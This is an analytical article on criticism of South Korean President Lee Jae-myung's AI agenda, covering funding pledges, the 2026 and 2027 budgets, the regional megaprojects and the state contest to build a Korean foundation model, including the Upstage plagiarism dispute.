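# Criticisms of Lee Jae-myung's AI agenda from industry, opposition and safety advocates

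## Lee's AI program and its critics

Lee Jae-myung, president of South Korea since June 2025, has put artificial intelligence at the center of his economic policy. He wants the country to become a top-three AI power, behind only the United States and China. His government buys computing power, pays for data and training, backs Korean companies that build their own AI models, seeks much larger private investment, and tries to keep the legal duties on AI companies light.

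Lee explained his haste in a speech to the National Assembly, the country's parliament, on 4 November 2025. He said a nation that was a day late fell a month behind in the industrial era and a year behind in the information era, but "in the AI era, being a day late means falling a generation behind." The translation comes from The Asia Business Daily's *[Full Text] President Lee* (2025). Lee added that the previous government had wasted time and slashed research budgets, so Korea now had to speed up to catch the leaders. These comparisons are rhetorical, and Lee did not estimate the effects of delay, but they do explain the program's urgency, with its short deadlines and large increases in spending.

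Lee's aim has also grown. In *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (2026), given on his first anniversary in office, he promised that Korea would become "the first nation to fully integrate AI across industries and everyday life." A month later he told Korean residents in San Francisco that the country had so far learned from others and followed them, and that he now wanted it to lead by half a step (The Korea Times, *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity*, 2026). A critic could fairly find the program on course for third place but nowhere near leading.

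A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model trained on broad data and used to build many applications. Companies train and run these models on GPUs, chips that mostly come from the US designer Nvidia. An NPU is a chip specialized for running AI models, and Korean firms such as FuriosaAI make them. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without depending on a foreign company or government. Korean officials also often talk about physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and factory machines, because they think the country's manufacturers give it an advantage there.

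### The program in outline

- In April 2025 Lee opened his presidential campaign with a visit to FuriosaAI. He promised an era of 100 trillion won in AI investment, at least 50,000 GPUs and a "Korean version of ChatGPT" free to every citizen, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025) reported.
- In August 2025 his planners published a five-year program for government that adopted the top-three goal. The same month the national model contest got under way: the government supports competing Korean teams that build foundation models, and drops some of them at each evaluation.
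- In November 2025 Lee presented his first full budget, which raised AI spending from 3.3 trillion won to 10.1 trillion.
- In January 2026 the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, took effect. Parliament had passed it in December 2024, before Lee came to office.
- In February 2026 the government adopted an AI action plan for the years to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Among much else it calls for world leadership in physical AI by 2030 and for a national "superintelligence" institute by the end of 2026.
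- In June 2026 Lee unveiled three regional "megaprojects", in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centers. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two big Korean makers of memory chips, said they would invest 800 trillion won in the southwest, according to 여, 손 and 이 (2026), in *"韓 대도약 전환점"…서남권 800兆 반도체·AI센터 띄운다(종합)*.
- On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, with 9.4 trillion won for AI at the science ministry. Part of it pays for a new project, more ambitious than the national model contest, to build a model that can compete with the world's best.

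The last figure covers a single ministry, while the 10.1 trillion won of the year before covered the whole government, so the lower number does not indicate a cut. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, put the ministry's share of all planned government spending on AI at 57 percent, and its increase over 2026 at 84 percent.

### Who decides

Lee is closely involved in the program. He chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which drew up the action plan, and one of his senior secretaries chairs a council of chief AI officers, who are vice ministers from across the government. When he announced the megaprojects, he said he would look after them personally. The Korea Herald's *Lee to preside over meeting on 3 megaprojects* (2026) reported that he was due to lead a meeting on their progress in late September.

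The committee's action plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a deadline and a ministry responsible for carrying it out. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) has 121 of them, followed by the education ministry with 32. Although the plan is dated February, 81 of the deadlines fall in the first quarter of 2026. The science ministry also runs most of the AI program and enforces the AI Basic Act, so it both promotes the industry and regulates it.

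Budgets and laws must pass the National Assembly, where Lee's Democratic Party has a majority. The party and the government agree on priorities before a budget gets there. In August 2026 they placed the megaprojects and AI first among five spending directions for 2027, according to *당정, 내년 800조원대 슈퍼예산…“3대 메가·AI 집중 투자”* (정, 2026). The opposition can then bargain over the budget, and in the 2027 negotiations the parties cut 6.2 trillion won and added 10.3 trillion. But the science ministry's AI funding stayed at the level the government had proposed. The final vote was 181 to 34, with 36 abstentions.

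### What supporters say the first year achieved

The fullest list is in a review of Lee's first year for the news site iNews24, 윤 (2026), in *[이재명 정부 1년]③'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제*. The review opens with the admission that the top-three goal had looked a little reckless when Lee announced it. It lists as achievements the tripled budget, 260,000 advanced GPUs from Nvidia, four teams at work in the national model contest, the AI Basic Act in force and a special law for AI data centers. Google DeepMind had signed a research agreement and planned an AI campus in Seoul. OpenAI had opened its newest cybersecurity models to Korean institutions, and Japan was the only other Asian country given access. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told reporters that the country was progressing smoothly toward the top three.

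Most of these are inputs and agreements. The 260,000 GPUs, for instance, were a promise of priority supply by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang; the government had bought 13,000 early with its own supplementary budget. The nearest thing to a result is a ranking in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which credited South Korea with five notable AI models, against 50 for the United States, 30 for China, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. By that count South Korea ranks third, which already meets Lee's goal, but it is far behind China in second place. The count also doesn't measure how good the models are.

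The government's own planners were more cautious than the minister. In the action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) warned that even the planned 50,000 state GPUs would fall short of what a top-three position requires in quantity, performance and availability. The experts 윤 consulted saw real progress on infrastructure and institutions, and said the next task was to turn that progress into results in industry.

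### Who the critics are

Some critics of Lee's AI program want the state to do less, others want it to do more, and several want less in some parts of the program and more in others.

The People Power Party, the conservative main opposition, objects most loudly to the spending. Its lawmakers boycotted Lee's budget speech in November 2025, as The Asia Business Daily (2025) noted, and rallied against the next one a year later. Park Sung-hoon, the party's chief spokesperson, called the 2026 speech "the height of fiscal recklessness", according to The Korea Times' *DPK welcomes Lee's budget speech; PPP slams failure to address N. Korea* (2026). He was attacking the whole budget, of which AI is a small part, and the party's own politicians have also proposed spending heavily on AI. In its 2025 primary, Han Dong-hoon promised 200 trillion won for AI, twice Lee's figure, and Kim Moon-soo promised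 a 100 trillion won fund for startups. When the 2027 budget passed, the party took credit for cutting deficit bonds by 5 trillion won and restoring 10 trillion won to local governments in the talks, as 조 (2026) reported in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. The party wants less borrowing and a say in where the money goes, but it has not argued that South Korea should leave the AI race.

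Opposition politicians also distrust the motive behind the megaprojects. The Chinese news site 环球网's *“迄今为止最大胆举措”！李在明公布“三大超级项目”* (2026) notes that about 85 percent of voters in the southwest backed Lee in 2025. Some critics doubt that two rival conglomerates would have picked the same region at the same time without government pressure. Lee replied that the projects were for the future and had nothing to do with his approval ratings, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says mega development projects are for future, not approval ratings* (2026). His stated reason is that the chip sites around Seoul are running short of power and water. The voting figure shows that the choice of region suits Lee, but it is weak evidence about why he made it.

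Smaller parties have narrower complaints. The liberal Rebuilding Korea Party objects to how the two big parties settled the 2027 budget, especially the Future Response Fund, a new reserve of surplus tax revenue from the chip boom whose uses include growth projects. Its floor leader, Kim Jun-hyung, said the decisive talks took place behind closed doors and that disputed items went to a group that keeps no minutes. The Reform Party's Lee Jun-seok campaigned in 2025 for fair-use guidelines on the data that companies use to train AI. The action plan has since gone some way in that direction. It would let developers use a copyrighted work first and pay later if no market exists for the work and the owner has not opted out.

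Businesses mostly like the program but disagree about who benefits. Makers of AI chips (NPUs) want orders but so far have only a timetable. Under the action plan, the science ministry is to work out by the end of 2026 how the state will adopt Korean AI chips, and to acquire them in stages up to 2030. Companies that sell models and services also want buyers. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI startup 42Maru, complained during the 2025 campaign that he could see no industrial strategy in any candidate's pledges, and asked whether conglomerates or startups were supposed to lead. By December 2026 he was hopeful about the new budget, but he wanted the government to create early demand and to judge its spending by how many companies grew through AI and what they produced.

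The ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026) interviewed him and several others the day after the budget passed, in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the company ThinkforBL, accepted that a limited budget will always leave gaps, but said the government had to correct those caused by lopsided allocation. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association saw little in the budget for software companies. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the science university KAIST, feared that the rush to catch up would leave too little for basic research and asked for some attention to young researchers. The government has evidently heard the complaint about small firms. According to the headline of 방 (2026), *중기부 "3대 메가프로젝트 소외 해결"...내년 예산 18.3조 국회 통과*, the small-business ministry promoted its 2027 budget as a solution to exclusion from the megaprojects.

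Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the state to stop building public chatbots, because they take business from private companies. He wants it to buy commercial Korean services instead, so that startups have a first customer to show to others. He also wants it to publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and to reserve some for small firms and university laboratories. The government can partly answer the first point, because its "AI for All" service, the successor to the free Korean ChatGPT of 2025, runs on Korean models and is operated by private consortia. But those consortia are led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, established companies that don't need help finding a first customer.

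Other academics doubted the program's premise from the start. Hong In-gi of Kyung Hee University warned in 2025 that a government-led model could slow private innovation, as state-led telecom projects had. Kwak Gyu-tae of Soonchunhyang University said Korea should admit it was behind in basic AI technology and settle for being a fast follower. Lee has since rejected that advice in terms close to Kwak's own.

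Civil society groups and AI safety specialists want stronger state oversight of AI, while most companies would prefer less. Groups such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the lawyers' association Minbyun want the AI Basic Act to give enforceable rights to people affected by AI decisions, such as job applicants. Safety specialists worry more about the most powerful models, and want the Korea AI Safety Institute, the state body that evaluates models for risk, to have the staff and authority to test them properly.

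Some members of Lee's own party side with the companies on this. In April 2025, two months before Lee took office, the Democratic Party lawmaker Hwang Jung-a proposed postponing the Act's duties on businesses for three years.

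## Whether the investment pledges can be paid for and carried out

The sums attached to Lee's AI program range from 25 trillion won to 4,755 trillion won. Some cover only state spending, some combine public and private money, and the largest consist mostly of what companies say they will invest. A fair criticism of one sum therefore may not apply to another.

### The campaign pledge of 100 trillion won

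Lee made his 100 trillion won pledge on 14 April 2025. He also promised the free Korean ChatGPT, a national AI data cluster, a joint investment fund with foreign partners, AI colleges at regional universities and looser regulation. Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party lawmaker and founder of the software company AhnLab, asked on Facebook the same day whether this was "K-NVIDIA Season 2", mocking Lee's earlier idea of a Korean Nvidia in which the public would own a share. "When ignorant, all they shout is public, free, and unconditional investment," he wrote, as translated in Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo*.

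As governor of Gyeonggi province, Lee had backed a public food-delivery app that was supposed to eliminate fees. Ahn said the app had failed because it was inconvenient and uncompetitive, and he thought a state chatbot would repeat the mistake. That comparison is somewhat weaker now that the government has given the free AI service to private consortia to run. Ahn also pointed out that Lee promised to support Korean AI chips while opposing an exemption from the 52-hour working week, which Ahn considered essential for chip developers. Those two commitments do conflict, but the conflict concerns labor law, and more spending would not resolve it.

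Neither argument addressed the pledge's weakest part, the source of the money. According to 비즈한국's *100 Trillion Won Support*, Lee's campaign cited the previous government's plan to attract 65 trillion won of private investment, plus an increase in state spending. If the campaign meant to count all 65 trillion, nearly two-thirds of the pledge was private money that Lee's predecessor had already planned to attract. The People Power Party was in a weak position to criticize this, because critics found its own candidate Kim Moon-soo's 100 trillion won fund no more realistic. Lee Jun-seok of the Reform Party named no sum. He said private investment was the basis of the industry, and that talk of 100 or 200 trillion won showed a poor understanding of it.

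AI companies welcomed the attention but complained that the presidential candidates had given little thought to how to raise the money or use it well. In Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Candidates Pledge Hundreds of Trillions in Investment*, Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said the pledges concentrated on supplying AI and neglected the demand for it. Ha Jung-woo, who then ran Naver's AI Innovation Center, thought it unrealistic to follow the United States and China and advised looking at countries such as Britain and France. His advice is consistent with the goal of ranking in the top three, since a country that wants to rank third has to beat Britain and France. After the election, Lee made Ha his senior secretary for AI.

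### The five-year plan

The next figure, 210 trillion won, came with the government's five-year program in August 2025. It covers the whole policy agenda, including safety, regional growth and measures against the falling birth rate. AI gets 25 trillion won, about 12 percent. The government said it would fund the program without adding to the fiscal burden, with 116 trillion won from spending cuts and 94 trillion from higher revenue.

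Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Gov't AI initiative faces financing questions* called the government's plans unrealistic without higher taxes. National debt had grown by 120 trillion won in a year, to more than 1,300 trillion, and the deficit stood at 4.2 percent of GDP. An economics professor who asked not to be named said that AI's share was not overwhelmingly large, but that the government could hardly do without the rest of the agenda. If money ran short, AI might lose funding.

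The 2027 budget proposal forecast 584.4 trillion won of national tax revenue, 194.2 trillion more than in the 2026 budget, because the memory chip boom had pushed up corporate and income tax. That one-year increase is twice the extra revenue the plan needed over five years. The government also reported 38.6 trillion won of savings for 2027, a third of its five-year target for cuts. The experts were still right to doubt the plan in August 2025, because it did not assume a windfall of this size.

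People in the AI industry worried about how the plan would be carried out. In Asia Business Daily's *National Policy Planning Committee's 'AI Action Plan' Falls Short*, one manager at a large company compared it to a department store catalog because it listed goals without explaining how to meet them. Another feared that money without a plan would be easy to exploit, and reported an industry joke about people quitting their jobs to found AI companies and live on policy funding. Startups expected Naver and LG to take most of the support, because large firms can match the state's investment with their own. These remarks were anonymous and made on the day of the announcement. The action plan answered the complaint about method six months later, but its deadlines don't prevent the waste these people feared.

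The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had raised the funding question a month before the plan came out, in The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025). It emphasized talent more than Korean critics did. South Korea educates many AI specialists, but ranked fourth from last among OECD countries in keeping them, as many leave for Japan, North America and Europe. The institute's technology tracker placed the country between fourth and eleventh in the AI fields it covers, with India third in all of them. The institute took Lee's appointments, including Ha's, as a sign that he was serious, but warned that without clear funding and better retention his plans could become a "cautionary tale of top-down tech boosterism."

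That warning now looks wrong about funding, but its other point still holds. The 2027 proposal allocates 2.1 trillion won to AI education and training for 3.9 million people, from schoolchildren to job seekers. This will raise general skill levels, but it gives leading researchers no particular reason to stay in Seoul. As a stopgap, Ko Byoung-chul, the computer scientist who wants the state to buy Korean AI services, suggested to Kim that retired AI experts return as mentors for projects at universities and small firms.

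OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) gives a third figure, 150 trillion won, for the AI investment that the government had pledged over Lee's term "through public–private collaboration." The report does not divide the sum between the state and private investors. The National Growth Fund, a public-private fund that the government planned for AI, chips, batteries and other advanced industries, is the same size, so OpenAI may have counted money for several industries as AI investment.

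### The 2026 budget and "AI washing"

By November 2025 the argument had shifted from how to raise the money to how to control it. The tripling of the AI budget for 2026 slightly overstates the increase, because a supplementary budget had already raised the 2025 figure to about 5.7 trillion won. The 10.1 trillion won for 2026 was somewhat less than double that amount.

The best-documented criticism came from the National Assembly Budget Office, which analyzes spending plans for lawmakers. Large public projects in South Korea normally have to pass a preliminary feasibility study, which tests whether they are worth their cost. The office found that some AI projects were exempt because the budget system classed them as telecommunications, although they looked more like support for industry, small business or farming. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025),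 an official from the office said that large projects might go ahead without any feasibility review and that the exemption should end.

The office also objected to AX-Sprint 300, a scheme to bring AI products to market. The ten participating ministries separately ran projects with the same content and applied the feasibility rules inconsistently. Critics found similar overlaps between two ministries' public data projects and between two other ministries' medical AI projects. A planned national institute for general-purpose AI had no organizational structure or cost estimate.

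Lawmakers also suspected ministries of what Koreans call "AI washing", or putting an AI label on an old project to ask for new money. Cho Jung-hun of the People Power Party complained that every ministry now had AI funds worth hundreds of billions of won or more, and that the government could end up operating dozens of them. He wanted the finance ministry to add them all up so that parliament could look for duplicates. Noh Jong-myeon of the governing Democratic Party suggested reviewing all the suspended AI items together, and the budget committee's chairman, Han Byung-do, of the same party, ordered the ministry to hand over a breakdown.

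Han defended the spending by recalling that people had once thought it crazy to make South Korea an internet powerhouse. In Asia Business Daily's *[Budget Focus] Controversy Over "Everyone Allocating AI Budgets"*, a finance ministry official said the ministry had already filtered out relabeled projects, with help from a state institute that evaluates research programs, and had sorted out those that seemed to overlap. The official added that the National AI Strategy Committee would guard against waste from then on.

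That may well be true, but the official didn't list the rejected projects or say how much money was saved, and parliament evidently lacked a ministry-by-ministry breakdown when it began its review. The reply also doesn't address the Budget Office's main point. A project can genuinely involve AI and still be a poor use of money, and the feasibility study exists to catch that. Lee chairs the committee that is supposed to prevent waste, so it is hardly an independent check on his program.

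### The regional megaprojects

The sums became far larger on 29 June 2026, when Lee presented his three megaprojects. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an official account, put their cost at 1,558 trillion won. This includes the 800 trillion from Samsung and SK hynix for four memory-chip factories, and 550 trillion from companies including SK, GS and Naver for AI data centers. The account does not itemize the remaining 208 trillion, but its other projects are physical AI and a hub in the southeast for chip materials and equipment.

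The Korea Times reported a total of 4,755 trillion won for the same initiative, three times as much, without breaking it down. The government's debt forecasts imply a 2026 GDP of about 2,740 trillion won, so the smaller total is more than half of a year's output and the larger is about 1.7 times a year's output. The smaller total is safer to use because most of it can be traced to named projects.

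At least 1,350 trillion won of the pledged investment is company money, more than one and a half times the 2027 state budget. The state plans to contribute 6 trillion won directly to the southwestern chip cluster over four years, including 1.5 trillion in 2027. The usual objection that the country cannot afford Lee's AI program therefore makes little sense here. The risk is that the companies will build less than they announced, or build it later, because the memory chip business is cyclical and chipmakers can postpone factories when prices fall.

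The People Power Party objected mainly to the politics of the projects. Lee answered in a post on X on 4 July that he would have launched them before the 3 June local elections if he had wanted to lift his approval ratings. This is a fair reply to the charge that he was chasing votes in those elections, but it does not explain the choice of region.

Lee says power and water are running short around Seoul, but their supply is also the main practical doubt about the new sites. The first phase of the data centers is to have a capacity of 8.4 gigawatts, equal to the output of six of South Korea's newest nuclear reactors. The chip factories will also need electricity and large amounts of clean water. Ko told Kim that the government had to secure power grids and water for the data centers, and train specialists for industrial sites, while it bought chips.

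The government promised the companies faster permits, land, power and water, and set aside 2.1 trillion won in its 2027 proposal for power, water and industrial sites. But much of the burden may fall on the state utility, Korea Electric Power Corporation, which builds and runs the grid. In August 2025 The Korea Times reported that the utility still carried nearly 29 trillion won in deficits accumulated since 2021, and that its borrowing was approaching the legal limit. If it could not borrow, it would have to raise electricity prices, which the government had avoided for households since 2023. People could then pay for part of the program through their power bills, even though the budget can easily afford it.

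### The 2027 budget and the chip boom

Lee's second full budget, proposed in September 2026, would raise spending on "three megaprojects + AI" from 10.8 trillion won to 21.3 trillion, according to 박 (2026), in *821조 슈퍼예산 편성...AI·반도체·청년 미래대응 집중*. Spending on physical AI would rise from 0.9 trillion to 3.1 trillion, with trials in eight fields, including factories, farming and care work. The largest single item, 4.7 trillion, was for a new project to build a frontier model that can compete with the world's best. The state would take an equity stake and share any profits. 손 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] '초격차 성장' 821조 쏟는다*, attributed this to the government's belief that it must act as an early investor and an early customer for new industries.

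The People Power Party called the proposed budget reckless. It totaled 820.9 trillion won, up 12.8 percent, the fastest growth on record, The Korea Times reported. By the usual measures, it was less reckless than the previous budget, because the government expected the deficit to shrink from 3.9 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent and debt to fall from 51.6 percent of GDP to 48.3 percent. Debt would still grow by 106 trillion won, to about 1,520 trillion, but the government expected the economy to grow faster.

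Much of the fight in parliament was over the Future Response Fund. The government wanted to put 162.3 trillion won of tax revenue above the ten-year trend into the fund. About 45.4 trillion would pay for projects in 2027, including some of the AI program, and 12.5 trillion would reduce new government borrowing. The remaining 104.4 trillion would stay in reserve.

The People Power Party wanted the government to repay debt first. It also feared that the fund would widen the government's discretion, weaken parliament's control over spending and reduce grants to local governments, as 조 reported. Its objection about debt is serious, because the state would add 106 trillion won to its debt in the same year that it set 104 trillion aside. The government argues that a reserve lets it keep spending steady when revenue drops, without an emergency budget each time.

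On 2 December the two parties compromised and the National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won, 13.3 percent more than in 2026. Lawmakers approved more than the government had asked for, for the first time in five years, according to 박 (2026) in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. They cut the fund's project spending to 39 trillion won. The government can now change the fund's spending by up to 20 percent without a vote, instead of the 30 percent it wanted, and can use the surplus to redeem bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Some of the extra money, 2.9 trillion won, went to jobs, consumer finance and housing, according to Oh (2026) in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*.

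Experts disagreed about the deal. The headline of 박 (2026), *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*, contrasts the view that the state was still borrowing in order to save with the view that the deal was a reasonable compromise. Both seem right. The deal gave parliament more control and opened a way to repay debt, but the state will go on borrowing while it holds a large reserve.

A more serious problem is that the windfall may not last. Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains beyond the tech sector* (2026) warned that it may disappear from 2029. Lee's program is unusually exposed because the chip market supplies both the state's extra revenue and the profits Samsung and SK hynix would use to build their factories. If demand for AI hardware slumped, public and private money could run short at the same time.

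### State spending set against the pledge

The table sorts the main figures, in trillions of won, by who is supposed to provide the money. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Figure | Years | State spending | Public or mixed funds | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign pledge of 100 | Five years | Not specified | Not specified | Up to 65, from the previous government's plan |
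| Five-year agenda of 210 | Five years | 210, of which 25 for AI | – | – |
| OpenAI's figure of 150 | Lee's term | – | 150, split not given | – |
| AI budget for 2026 | 2026 | 10.1 | – | – |
| Megaprojects, 1,558 | No end date given | Small so far | – | At least 1,350 |
| AI budget for 2027 | 2027 | About 16.5, or 21.3 with the megaprojects | – | – |
| Future Response Fund | 2027 | – | 162.3 paid in, as proposed; 39 for projects of all kinds | – |

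The 16.5 trillion won for 2027 is an estimate, calculated by dividing the science ministry's 9.42 trillion by the 57 percent share that 서 reported. The 21.3 trillion is less suitable for judging an AI pledge because it includes support for chipmaking, power lines and water. According to 정 (2026), *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*, only about 4 trillion of the AI money is for research, so most of the budget is the kind of non-research spending that worried the Budget Office.

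The 2026 and 2027 budgets together provide about 26.6 trillion won for AI, already more than the 25 trillion that the August 2025 plan set aside for five years, although the plan may have counted only new money. Whether Lee is on course for 100 trillion depends on what he promised. If the state has to provide all of it in the five budgets from 2026 to 2030, keeping spending at the 2027 level would bring the total to about 76 trillion. Reaching 100 trillion would take an average of more than 24 trillion a year from 2028, about 50 percent more than in 2027. That is possible, given that the AI budget has just grown by more than 60 percent in a year.

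If the 65 trillion won of private investment counts toward Lee's pledge, the state needs to find only 35 trillion and will pass that mark in 2028 without any further increase. If the megaproject promises also count, those made in a single afternoon exceeded the pledge more than thirteen times over, before anything had been built. The pledge still tests Lee only on the strict reading, which counts neither. Meeting it would then depend on three budgets, and two of them, for 2029 and 2030, fall in years when the chip windfall may be gone.

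## The state contest for a Korean model and reliance on foreign technology

The national model contest costs little compared with the megaprojects. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts its total state budget at about $350 million. But officials choose between companies more directly in the contest than in any other part of Lee's program, so it is a good test of the complaint that the state directs the industry too closely. The contest is also meant to give Korea a model of its own, so it bears on the complaint that the program leaves the country dependent on foreign technology.

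### How the contest works

The government announced the contest in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the science ministry picked five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. Their target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest global models. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams about every six months, cutting the field to four, then three, then two by the end of 2026, and to support the final two through 2027.

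The teams get computing power, data and help with hiring. Kan and colleagues write that in the first round, the state rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and let the other three teams use them. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams shared. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. In return, the teams must publish their technology openly.

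Benchmarks (standardized tests of AI models) count for 40 of the contest's 100 points, an expert panel for 35 and user tests for 25. The companies design their own models, so the state exercises control mainly by deciding what counts as a Korean model and what counts as a good one, and both decisions have caused problems.

### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Doing so would have broken the contest's central rule. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that Ko cited as evidence a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between certain "LayerNorm" parameters in the two models.

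That sounds damning, but it is weak evidence. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

LayerNorm parameters are weights that rescale the signals inside a model. They normally start near 1, and many stay fairly close to it during training. If two unrelated lists each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, the average product of their entries is 1 × 1 = 1. The average square in each list is the squared mean plus the variance, or 1 + 0.18² = 1.0324. Their cosine similarity is therefore about 1/1.0324, or 0.97, without any copying. The 0.18 is an illustration, not a measurement of either model, but any two lists clustered around the same positive number will have a high cosine similarity.

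A better test subtracts each list's mean before computing cosine similarity, which gives the Pearson correlation. Unrelated lists then score near zero. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage ran this test and found no shared pattern. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism.

Upstage also opened its training records at a public session streamed on YouTube on 2 January. The records showed the model's error starting high and falling gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights. An adapted copy of a finished model would normally start with a much lower error, so these records are more persuasive than any similarity score. Ko apologized the next day and said he had gone public before cross-checking his claim.

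### Naver Cloud and the definition of independence

Naver Cloud's model used video and audio encoders from Alibaba's open Qwen models. Encoders turn images and sound into numbers a model can process. According to its own technical report, Naver had kept Alibaba's trained weights unchanged. Weights hold what a model has learned, so Naver had reused the results of Alibaba's training as well as the encoders' design. On 15 January the ministry dropped Naver for this, even though its model had passed the benchmark evaluation. It also dropped NC AI, whose model had not passed that evaluation.

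The contest guidelines defined an independent model as a domestic one designed and pretrained from scratch and free of licensing problems. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify. The ministry gave more detailed requirements when it announced the results, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. A team must do all the training itself, even if it uses open-source tools. No outside license may limit Korean control of the model, and the team must be open about its sources and respect their licenses.

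Naver answered that nobody could revoke its license for the Qwen encoder and that it could replace the encoder with its own, but it accepted the decision. Others in the industry objected that the ministry had left the rules unclear. The Asia Business Daily's *Endless Debate Over Independence of Korean AI Models* described how, in the weeks before the decision, three of the five teams faced accusations over Chinese technology and the ministry said only that the expert evaluators would judge. Kan and colleagues write that the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that foreign architectures were acceptable but that even auxiliary parts had to be trained from scratch.

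Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung replied that Naver had never asked about the encoders beforehand, according to the transcript of the ministry's briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said the other teams had passed the same test, and that Upstage and SK Telecom had fallen short only in how they credited sources. But he also promised more specific standards, which suggests the earlier ones were unclear. On 27 January a senior ministry official said more clearly that teams may use open models from abroad but must demonstrate their own distinct ability throughout development, including pretraining (The Asia Business Daily's *[The National AI Team Trapped by the Independence Dilemma] "Reference Allowed*).

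Whether the rule is right depends on what independence is for. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the right to modify and run a model is what matters, and that building one from scratch is not essential. By that standard, Naver probably should have stayed in the contest. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University took the stricter view that a sovereign model must carry no risk of technological dependence. This view has a practical advantage, because a company that can only reuse Alibaba's encoder will have no newer one to use if Alibaba stops publishing them. Even so, the contest produces limited independence. One industry representative said all five teams had apparently started from Chinese architectures.

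### The elimination of Motif

Naver and NC AI declined to compete for the vacant place, and in February the ministry gave it to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people. On 18 August it eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. The reporter Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, noted that Motif's model had just scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a global benchmark, which put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

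Two days later the ministry published the leading score and the average for each part of the evaluation, reported by 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*:

| Test | Maximum points | Highest score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Korean state benchmark | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Panel of 10 experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
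| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

Upstage advanced without coming first in any part of the evaluation. According to Kan and colleagues, Motif came last with both the experts and the users. It trailed the best team by 2.4 points in the expert evaluation and 5 points in the user tests. Motif was 10 points ahead of Upstage on the index, but the conversion to contest points reduced that lead to about 2.5.

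Kan and colleagues called the result "baffling". They objected that users knew which company had made each model, which may have favored well-known companies, and that outsiders did not know what tasks the users had tried. They thought expert criteria such as "ecosystem impact" suited large companies. They had also heard that reviewers worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, even though the contest requires teams to publish their technology. Ryu explained that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application.

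The ministry's decision is defensible in principle. A model can do well on a benchmark because its developers tuned it for that benchmark, and a Korean model also has to suit Korean users and factories. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, suggested giving an outside index no more than 20 to 30 percent of the marks, so that public money is not spent on chasing a foreign leaderboard. The outside index had 25 percent. But Lee also said that usability needed reproducible measurements, such as response time and running cost, instead of impressions (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The disclosure of 20 August doesn't meet that standard, because it gives the size of the panels and the weight of each test but not the tasks.

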